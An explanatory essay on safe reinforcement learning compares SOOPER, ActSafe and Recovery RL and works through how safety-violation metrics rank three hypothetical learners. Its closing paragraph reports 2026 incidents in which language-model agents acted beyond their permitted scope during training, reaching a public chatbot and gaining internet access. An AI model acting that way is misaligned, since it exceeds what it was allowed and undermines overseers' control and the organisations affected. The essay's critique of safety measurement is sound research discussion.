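With a limit of 25 and a γ of 0.99, a robot at step 100 might have a cost of 20 so far. A forecast of 10 is discounted to 3.7, so the sum is 23.7 and the learning policy continues. A forecast of 15 is discounted to 5.5, so the sum is 25.5 and the prior policy takes over.

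SOOPER makes the forecast deliberately pessimistic by training several neural networks to predict how the robot will move and raising the forecast wherever their predictions disagree. The forecast is therefore higher in situations the robot has rarely met, and the prior policy takes over early. As data accumulates, the networks agree more often and the learning policy is used more.

The learning policy practises on imagined episodes generated by these networks, where a crash does no harm. An imagined episode ends when the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. If a safe route earns more than that, the agent learns to prefer it. A bonus for visiting situations where the networks' predictions differ encourages the agent to collect data that would resolve the difference.

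In experiments, the agent called on the prior policy less as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues let the imagined episodes continue past the takeover, the agent got no signal that it had relied on the prior policy, and its costs stayed high on two tasks.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Under Theorem 1, the policy that SOOPER runs in each episode has an expected discounted cost within the limit. This holds for all episodes together with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

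- The random disturbances to the robot's movement follow a bell curve, with the same spread at every step and no connection between one step and the next.
- A small change in the situation or the action makes only a small difference to what happens next, to the reward and to the cost. The designer knows how large the difference can be.
- The robot's true behaviour belongs to a family of smooth functions whose complexity has a known bound, so data from one situation is informative about similar ones.
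- The prior policy meets the cost limit under every model of the robot that is plausible before online learning starts.

The theorem also requires the model to be well calibrated, meaning the robot's true behaviour lies inside the model's error bars for every situation and action.

The last assumption matters most because SOOPER has no safer fallback than the prior policy. For example, a prior policy whose simulator left out tyre slip might have a real cost of 40 against a limit of 25. An accurate forecast would make that policy take over at the first step, and the episode would have a cost of 40. A forecast that was too low would let the agent explore first and then hand control to the same unsafe policy.

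A miscalibrated model can break the guarantee even if the prior policy is safe. Without discounting, an agent that has incurred a cost of 19 can continue if the model forecasts that the prior policy will add 5, because the total of 24 is within the limit. If the prior policy would actually add 15, the episode ends at a cost of 34 or higher.

Designers can't fully check either condition on a real robot. In the experiments, the error bars come from how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice. But networks trained on the same data can make similar wrong predictions about a situation missing from that data.

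Safety in "every episode" means that the theorem limits the average cost of each policy, as in the zero-violation proofs for small CMDPs, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. Because the cost is discounted, late violations also add little to the total. With a γ of 0.99, 500 consecutive unsafe steps at the end of a 1,000-step episode have a discounted cost of only about 0.65. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints that must hold in particular states with high probability for future work.

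A related method, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), comes closer to the strict standard by bounding the probability that the system ever leaves a safe region. The agent may act freely only where a backup controller could very probably return the system to a region where the controller can keep it indefinitely. If the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure over 1,000 steps, the tolerance per step is 0.001%. With 1,000 steps per episode, a run of 10,000 episodes could still include about 100 unsafe ones. The designer has to supply both the backup controller and the region where it can keep the system. Goodall and Belardinelli say the guarantee applies after the learned model has been calibrated, so it doesn't cover violations before then.

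### Five simulated tasks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, walking with a humanoid body and driving a race car around obstacles. They trained each prior policy on an altered version of the task, with a different motor strength or pole length, for example, then continued training on the true version. This imitates the move from a simulator to a real machine.

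The main comparison is between SOOPER and three other algorithms that started from the same prior policy. SAILR, from 2021, also hands control to a backup policy when the agent is in danger. CRPO and a Lagrangian-style method called Primal-Dual have no safety guarantee during learning, but Wendl and colleagues include them because practitioners would typically use them to refine an existing policy.

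The training measure is the largest cumulative cost recorded during training. Each value is an undiscounted average over 128 episodes, and each experiment has five seeds. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and on each it earned at least as much reward as the other algorithms that met the limit. The paper reports the scores mainly as plots.

Taking the maximum is stricter than averaging over training. One unsafe policy is enough to put a run over the limit, and an agent can't improve its score by training safely for longer, as it can with the cost rate. Unlucky samples can also raise the maximum, so SOOPER staying under the limit is a stronger result than it would be with an average. However, the maximum doesn't show how many policies were unsafe.

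The average over 128 episodes can also hide a few episodes with very high cost. SOOPER's main loop collects one real episode at a time, so the 128 episodes are probably separate tests rather than training episodes. They do include the takeover rule, so they measure the two policies combined, not just the learning policy.

To test how much SOOPER depends on the theorem's conditions, Wendl and colleagues disturbed the agent's actions with random noise that didn't follow the assumed bell curve. SOOPER still met the limit with noise of up to 0.25 in either direction, on actions that range from −1 to 1. They credit the caution of the prior policy, which had never trained with such noise.

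The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite motion-capture delays and slow actuators. The prior policy came from a simulator, and the car then learned from its own driving. By the end of training, it earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and the reported costs stayed within the limit after every iteration.

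These costs are averages over five seeds, so one car could still have had a bad run. The cost of touching a tyre is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. This is a sensible way to represent damage, but a car could touch a tyre and still stay within the limit.

### ActSafe and its warm-up

SOOPER builds on ActSafe, an algorithm from an overlapping group at ETH Zurich. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar theorem, that every policy in training meets the limit with high probability. Its agent must start with at least one safe policy. The agent first ignores the task and runs the safe policies from which it will learn most about the environment, which lets it certify more policies as safe. It then maximises reward. SOOPER combines these two stages, so its agent works on the task from the beginning.

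The ActSafe experiments use small and larger tasks, with a different training measure for each. In the small tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the agent explores for ten episodes. As and colleagues report the total cost over all ten, which directly measures safety during training. ActSafe's total was zero, while a version that did not account for uncertainty and an older exploration algorithm with no safety constraint both incurred costs. Exploring cautiously lowered ActSafe's final reward.

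The large experiments use Safety Gym tasks in which the agent sees only images. As and colleagues concede that nobody can ensure safety with a randomly initialised neural network and no prior knowledge, so they let each agent collect data for 200,000 steps before the safety requirement begins. They describe this period, marked in grey on their plots, as supervised, with safety "not directly penalized".

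After the warm-up, each policy's cost is estimated from 50 episodes per epoch, and the cost limit is 25. ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods, including LAMBDA, a 2022 algorithm that also learns a model of its environment. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than ActSafe.

The warm-up is 4% of a 5-million-step run. If 5% of warm-up steps are unsafe, the total is 10,000 unsafe steps, which is small compared with the 120,000 that the limit permits over the remaining 4.8 million. But the agent would also average a cost of 50 per episode, twice the limit, over its first 200 episodes, which is hard to ignore if every episode is required to be safe.

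As and colleagues gave all the algorithms the same warm-up, so the comparison is fair. They also tried replacing the warm-up with 300,000 steps in a stand-in simulator, then training in an environment with different motors and floor friction. The full algorithm made this switch safely, but versions without its pessimism or its log-barrier penalty didn't always.

### Counting crashes on real robots

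Researchers who train physical robots have often counted failures, because someone has to repair the robot or reset the scene after each one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, training stops until someone wipes up the milk and replaces the carton.

Their method also switches between two policies. A task policy is trained to maximize reward, and a network called a safety critic estimates the probability that a proposed action will lead to a violation. When that probability is too high, a recovery policy takes over. Unlike SOOPER's prior policy, the recovery policy only has to steer the robot out of danger, and the task policy can then resume.

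An episode ends at the first violation, so counting violations is the same as counting failed episodes. Thananjeyan and colleagues combine this count with the number of completed tasks:

score = (1 + successes so far) / (1 + violations so far)

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation. It scored about three times higher on a real surgical robot, which had to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The researchers ran the hardware experiment with three seeds and plotted every run separately, which makes a dangerous run easier to spot than an average would.

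The ratio is a poor safety measure because a robot that never moves scores 1, the same as a robot that succeeds 50 times and crashes 50 times. Thananjeyan and colleagues also report the two counts separately in supplementary material. The counts are more useful to anyone paying for repairs.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The safety critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avoid it. SOOPER would have the same problem if its prior policy were bad.

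Conservative safety critics, another method from the same period, also uses a network to judge which actions are dangerous. According to As and colleagues, its theory bounds the probability that an update produces a policy that breaks the constraint. This bound is useful for designing updates, but it doesn't measure how many times the robot fails.

### Where the exploration cost went

Recovery RL trains its safety critic before online training starts, using recordings of violations that the researchers produced on purpose. For the navigation tasks and the surgical robot, they placed the agent in various spots and directed it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm must pull one block out from among others, they guided the gripper to the block and then added random movements that were likely to topple something.

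The score leaves out violations in the stored data. A method with 100 successes and 10 violations in online training scores 9.2. If its stored data contains another 50 violations, counting them would lower its score to 1.7. An agent that ignores safety and starts from scratch would get the same score with 100 successes and 60 violations.

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue for treating the two kinds of violation differently, because a person who slowly steers a robot into a foam block does less harm than an agent that hits it at full speed. Their supplementary material lists the number of violating states in each stored data set, so a reader can add them back. Most of the stored data also turned out to be unnecessary in the block task, where their method still performed well with 1,000 steps instead of 20,000.

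SOOPER and ActSafe also rely on experience from before the count begins:

| Work and experiment | Experience before the count begins | From the same environment as the counted training? |
|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, block task | 20,000 steps designed to include violations | Yes |
| As and colleagues, Safety Gym | 200,000 warm-up steps | Yes |
| As and colleagues, changed motors and floor | 300,000 simulator steps | No |
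| Wendl and colleagues, five simulated tasks | Prior policy trained on altered versions of the tasks | No |
| Wendl and colleagues, PointGoal1 | 2 million stored steps | Yes |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car with stored data | 25,000 real steps | Yes |

The last column matters because violations in a separate simulator break nothing. If engineers can build an accurate enough simulator, moving the dangerous part of learning into it makes training safer, and the count of zero for the physical robot is correct. The remaining drawbacks are the computing time and the effort of building the simulator.

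Stored data from the same environment is different because its violations happened on the machine that the algorithm is supposed to protect. The PointGoal1 data set has 2 million steps, while the whole online budget in another SOOPER experiment on that task was 200 episodes, or 200,000 steps at Safety Gym's usual episode length. If 5% of the stored steps were unsafe, the data set would contain 100,000 unsafe steps. An agent that spent all 200 online episodes exactly at a limit of 25 unsafe steps each would add 5,000. The guarantee would then cover less than a twentieth of all unsafe steps.

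The race-car experiment with stored data shows a more careful way to collect such data. The researchers collected their 25,000 real steps, roughly ten minutes of driving, with the policy they had trained in the simulator. That policy was already cautious enough to serve as SOOPER's prior policy in the first hardware test, so the collection was probably fairly safe. Reporting the safety cost of those ten minutes would show whether it was.

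Earlier work has the same gap. Dalal and colleagues' "safety layer" had zero violations during learning, but learning began after 1,000 episodes of random actions on each task. The SOOPER paper cites this procedure as a model for its warm-up.

### Comparing with an agent that starts from nothing

In the main SOOPER experiments, every algorithm starts from the same prior policy. This is the right design for finding which algorithm best uses a prior policy, but it doesn't measure how much safer the whole process is than ordinary learning from random weights. In Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian began with no knowledge of hazards, and its cost rate included all its mistakes. That rate isn't directly comparable to SOOPER's online costs, which cover only the learning that happened after the prior policy was in place.

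A fair comparison would count unsafe steps from the first step that any agent or person took in the real environment, including those in demonstrations, stored data, warm-up periods and online training, and would list simulator steps separately. Researchers could shift the curve of a method with a head start to the right by the amount of experience it had already used, as Yang and colleagues did for the pretrained part of their robot controller. The comparison should also report human effort, such as the four and a half hours people spent blocking an Atari agent's catastrophic actions, because a count of violations doesn't include it.

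The prior policy also helps the agent learn the task. To separate this benefit from safety, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in PointGoal1, which makes it harder to find. An agent that used the prior policy both as a fallback and as a starting point learned the task. An agent that had the same fallback but learned its own policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. When the fallback was a simple hand-written rule that braked the robot, an agent that started from the prior policy stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Braking may therefore be enough for safety in this task, and much of the prior policy's value may be that it speeds up learning.

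The comparison should also include the prior policy on its own, run for as many episodes as the learning agent, because an owner who already has a safe policy can keep using it. Wendl and colleagues report improvement over the prior policy, and the doubled reward on the race car is a good reason to keep learning.

Deciding whether to count violations in old data is harder. If a factory has years of logs that include accidents, an engineer deciding what to do next can reasonably ignore those accidents, because they would have happened without the training. Violations also matter less when many robots learn from the same data set. If 50 robots share a data set with 10,000 violations, that is only 200 per robot, which may be far fewer than each would cause if it learned alone. But if researchers collected the data specifically to train this agent, the violations count as part of its training.

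A prior policy from a simulator has to be checked on the real machine, even if the simulator seems perfect. It takes about 300 accident-free episodes to be 95% confident that serious accidents happen in fewer than 1% of episodes. If a designer tests three candidate policies and rejects two, the record should cover the runs of all three, including any accidents the rejected policies caused.

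## One training record scored by every measure

Three hypothetical agents, A, B and C, each train for ten episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25. Agent A has a cost of 25 in every episode. Agent B alternates between 50 and 0. Agent C has a cost of 160 in its first episode and 90 in its second, and takes no unsafe steps in the other eight. To keep the arithmetic simple, each episode runs a new policy, every unsafe step has a cost of 1, and outcomes are not random, so an episode's cost is also its policy's expected cost.

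The last column of the table shows learner C again after 90 more episodes without an unsafe step.

| Measure | A | B | C | C after 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Weak violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2,250 |
| Strong violation | 0 | 125 | 200 | 200 |
| CumViol | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Share of episodes above the limit | 0% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
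| Highest episodic cost | 25 | 50 | 160 | 160 |
| Final cost | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### After ten episodes

All three learners take 250 unsafe steps out of 10,000, so their cost rate, the cost per training step, is 0.025. Ten episodes at the limit would also total 250 unsafe steps, so the weak violation, which lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, is zero for all three. These two figures give no reason to prefer A to C, although 16% of the steps in C's first episode were unsafe.

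Strong violation adds up only the cost above the limit, and it does separate B from C. B exceeds the limit by 25 in each of five episodes, for a total of 125. C exceeds it by 135 and then by 65, for a total of 200. CumViol divides each total by the number of episodes times the limit, which is 250 here, giving 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C.

B looks worse than C by number of unsafe episodes (five against two) but better by average excess in those episodes (25 against 100). You need both measures to see how often each one broke the limit and by how much.

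Ranking the learners by final cost reverses the order. A, the only learner that never exceeded the limit, comes last, with a final cost of 25 against 0 for the other two. *CRAX* counts a policy as safe only if its cost is below 25, so A couldn't win the task however much reward it earned. Under the rules that Ray and colleagues proposed for Safety Gym, all three final policies meet the limit and all three runs have the same cost rate, so the learner with the highest final return wins. That might well be A, since crossing the edge of a hazard often saves time.

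The mixture policy from the regret proofs picks a training policy at random for each episode. Its expected cost is 25 for all three learners, which meets the limit. But C's mixture would run the 160-cost policy in one episode out of ten.

### After ninety more

The extra episodes cut C's cost rate and CumViol to a tenth of their earlier values, because both measures divide by the length of the run. The first two episodes are unchanged, the strong violation is still 200, and the highest cost is still 160.

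The weak violation falls to −2,250, so C could run 16 more episodes with a cost of 160 each and still have a weak violation below zero.

If A and B also continue their earlier patterns for 100 episodes, B's strong violation grows to 1,250, more than six times C's. The ranking of B and C therefore depends on when the researcher stops. C has the larger total after ten episodes, they tie at the fifteenth, and B has the larger total from the seventeenth onwards. Each ranking is correct for its run length, but neither shows that C has stopped violating the constraint while B has not. A plot of the running total would show this, since C's line is flat after the second episode and B's keeps climbing.

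A's strong violation is still zero after 100 episodes. It has also taken 2,500 unsafe steps, ten times as many as C.

### One long stretch or many short ones

Unlike these figures, EMCC depends on when the unsafe steps happen within an episode, because it uses the longest unbroken stretch of them. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) first defines it in a general form, as an average over all of training. If each rollout is one episode and the unsafe steps in each unsafe episode form a single unbroken stretch, the stretches cover 2.5% of every episode for A, 5% of every other episode for B, and 16% and 9% of C's first two. The average over ten episodes is 0.025 for all three, so the general form doesn't distinguish them either.

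The version in their results splits training into thirds and averages only the worst tenth of rollouts in each. A third of this record has three or four episodes, so the worst tenth is just the worst episode:

| Learner | First third | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Learner C was dangerous only at the start, while learner B was moderately dangerous throughout.

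Eckel and colleagues say that later rollouts can't influence the value for the first third. This holds for a run of fixed length, but a longer run has a longer first third. After 100 episodes, C's first third has 33 episodes, and its worst tenth is about three of them, with values of 0.16, 0.09 and 0, which average 0.083. Adding 90 safe episodes therefore roughly halves the score, even though the start of the run didn't change. The cost rate drops tenfold, so splitting the run into thirds reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

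The order also changes if C's violations are split into shorter stretches. If C repeatedly clips the edge of the forbidden area for four steps at a time, while A still makes one 25-step visit per episode, C's EMCC for the first third drops to 0.004, about a sixth of A's, but the numbers in the first table stay the same.

SOOPER's guarantee limits discounted cost, so the timing of unsafe steps also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, C's worst episode would meet a discounted limit of 25 if its stretch of 160 unsafe steps began after roughly the first 116 steps. Comparing SOOPER's guarantee with the other measures therefore requires a much smaller discounted limit.

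### Cost below the limit

Learner A has a perfect record, however long it trains, if only cost above the limit counts. If all cost counts, A is no better than C after ten episodes and ten times worse after a hundred.

The cost rate, which Ray and colleagues recommend, counts all cost incurred during training. It therefore favors agents that stay well below the limit, even though they lose a lot of reward. *CRAX* reports results for PPO-Lagrangian trained with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. The cost rate thus pushes agents into the range where extra caution loses the most reward. If the added safety is worth that loss, the designer should have set a lower limit.

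The disagreement exists only because the limit is positive. With a limit of zero, all cost is excess cost, so strong violation equals total cost and the three learners tie at 250. CumViol is undefined there because it divides by the limit. *CRAX* contrasts nuclear reactor control, which leaves no margin for error, with cars in traffic, where unpredictable pedestrians can make perfect safety unattainable. The dispute doesn't arise for the reactor, but both figures are useful for the car.

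### Safe episodes after unsafe ones

Safe episodes later in training can lower a score by offsetting earlier violations or by diluting them in an average. Under weak violation, each safe episode subtracts from the total. Under CumViol, a safe episode subtracts nothing but increases the number of episodes in the average. The cost rate falls in both ways, because unused allowance in one episode offsets excess cost in another, and a longer run averages the early cost over more training.

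Theorists now mostly oppose letting safe episodes offset violations. Stradi and colleagues call the strong measures "much more reasonable", and Zuo and colleagues consider weak regret inadequate for safety-critical tasks. This seems right for collisions, but it isn't right for every kind of harm. If a factory has a permit to release 250 kilograms of a chemical over ten days, and only the total affects the river, then B's pattern of 50 and 0 is as good as A's steady 25. The weak measure is correct for that permit, because the strong one would penalise B for a pattern that does no extra harm.

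Dilution is harder to defend as a measure of harm, although it makes runs of somewhat different lengths comparable. Publishing the strong violation with the number of episodes solves most of this problem, because readers can see the total and also calculate CumViol.

### The case for judging only the final policy

Someone who cares only about the final policy can dismiss nearly all of this, and has good reasons to.

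If training takes place in a simulator, C's 160 unsafe steps harm nobody. Ray and colleagues themselves say that dangerous exploration in a simulator is "usually not concerning". The full *CRAX* evaluation took hundreds of training runs and trillions of simulated steps, which no laboratory could do with real robots. The simulated robots drove through hazards and broke speed limits without causing any damage.

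Deployment can also last far longer than training. If the owner runs each final policy for 10,000 episodes, A's policy takes 250,000 unsafe steps, while B's and C's take none. The 250 unsafe steps in training hardly matter by comparison, so a buyer would be right to use the table that ranks A last.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) presents a theoretical version of this position. It distinguishes guarantees about the whole learning process from last-iterate guarantees, which concern the reward and safety of the deployed policy. It aims for the second kind, partly because many older proofs covered only averages or mixtures.

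The other argument is that agents learn from violations. In *CRAX*, every method tested for training violations noticeably exceeded the cost limit on Point Push and Point Circle, which the paper attributes to agents having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before they can avoid them. P3O had the most violations on nearly every task, and on Humanoid Velocity its average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself. It also learned fastest. The area under its reward curve averaged 0.59 of what it would have been if P3O had earned the best final reward throughout training, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. In a simulator, faster learning is well worth this overshoot, and penalising it might make the robot more timid without benefiting anyone.

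This second argument is weaker than the first. Eckel and colleagues argue that an agent learns more from some violations than from others. Steps along the edge of a forbidden area help it locate the boundary, while a long stay in the middle adds little. If so, many of the unsafe steps in a typical run do little even to help the agent learn.

*CRAX* also comes close to directly testing whether unrestricted violations early in training help an agent learn. The researchers trained plain PPO, which ignores cost, for half of the steps on the hardest level of four tasks, then used the resulting policy as the starting point for a safe algorithm. These agents finished ahead of agents trained safely from the start only on Walker Pathway, where the latter had become too cautious to use their cost allowance. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS was over the limit after the switch, so safe training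 apparently doesn't always undo what an agent learned while ignoring cost.

Learner B shows another limit of final costs. Its final policy has a cost of 0 because training stopped after an even number of episodes. If training had stopped one episode earlier, the final cost would have been 50. This is irrelevant to a buyer of that particular policy, which no longer changes. But it matters a lot to a researcher who wants to know whether B's algorithm produces safe policies, and who could not detect the problem from the final cost alone.

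### Learning on real systems

Some agents train outside a simulator, where the claim that training harms nobody no longer holds. Wendl and colleagues let a remote-controlled race car continue learning from its own driving. The Recovery RL experiments trained a surgical robot on the hardware itself. *CRAX* credits SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm in this field, to the 2020 paper *Learning to walk in the real world with minimal human effort*. These experiments are small, and most training runs in this literature are still simulated, but safe exploration research is supposed to prepare for training outside a simulator.

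Ray and colleagues argued that for many problems, no simulator will exist or the available ones won't be accurate enough, particularly where an agent interacts with people. Their examples of possible harm include a system that gives misleading answers about medical emergencies and a recommender system that exposes users to psychologically harmful content, and a physics engine seems unlikely to help with either.

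In its 2019 announcement of Safety Gym, OpenAI pointed out that a factory can put a barrier around a learning robot arm or shut it down whenever somebody comes close, but that such measures "won't always be possible" for systems that work under a wider range of conditions. Even where a barrier protects people, the arm can still damage itself by hitting the table, so the training record then measures the cost of repairs.

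The three learners' repair bills depend on how the machine breaks. Suppose a part fails after 100 unsafe steps in total, and each repair resets the count. Every learner then needs two repairs in ten episodes, because each takes 250 unsafe steps. Total cost is the right measure here, and A's strong violation, which is zero, is misleading. Now suppose instead that the part overheats after 100 unsafe steps in one episode but cools completely before the next. Only C breaks it, in its first episode, and the highest episodic cost is the right measure.

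The overheating also ends C's run, at least until someone fixes the robot. Without a repair, the later safe episodes that improved its averages couldn't happen. A simulator starts every episode with an undamaged machine, so an average over training can include episodes that a real robot would have been too damaged to run.

Wendl and colleagues take the opposite of the final-policy view. They accept poor performance while the agent learns but require every policy during training to meet the limit, and only A passes. Whether that strictness is worth the lost reward depends on the robot. It probably isn't for a cheap toy car that anyone can put back on the track.

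Training violations in simulators are also worth reporting. Researchers use simulators both to train policies for deployment and to compare algorithms that others might run on a real robot. A simulated crash does no damage in either case, but in a comparison it is evidence about how often the real robot would crash while learning. An engineer choosing between B's algorithm and C's for a machine that will learn while in use can't get that evidence from a table of final costs.

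In 2026, violations during training also became a practical concern for companies that train language models, because some of their agents acted outside their permitted scope. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case (an evidence-based argument about risk),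 before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, so OpenAI's proposal applies the idea at an earlier stage. The cost rate, strong violation, CumViol and EMCC were not designed for such agents. All four need a signal that marks each unsafe step, and an agent that escapes its permitted environment may do harm that no one thought to assign a cost.
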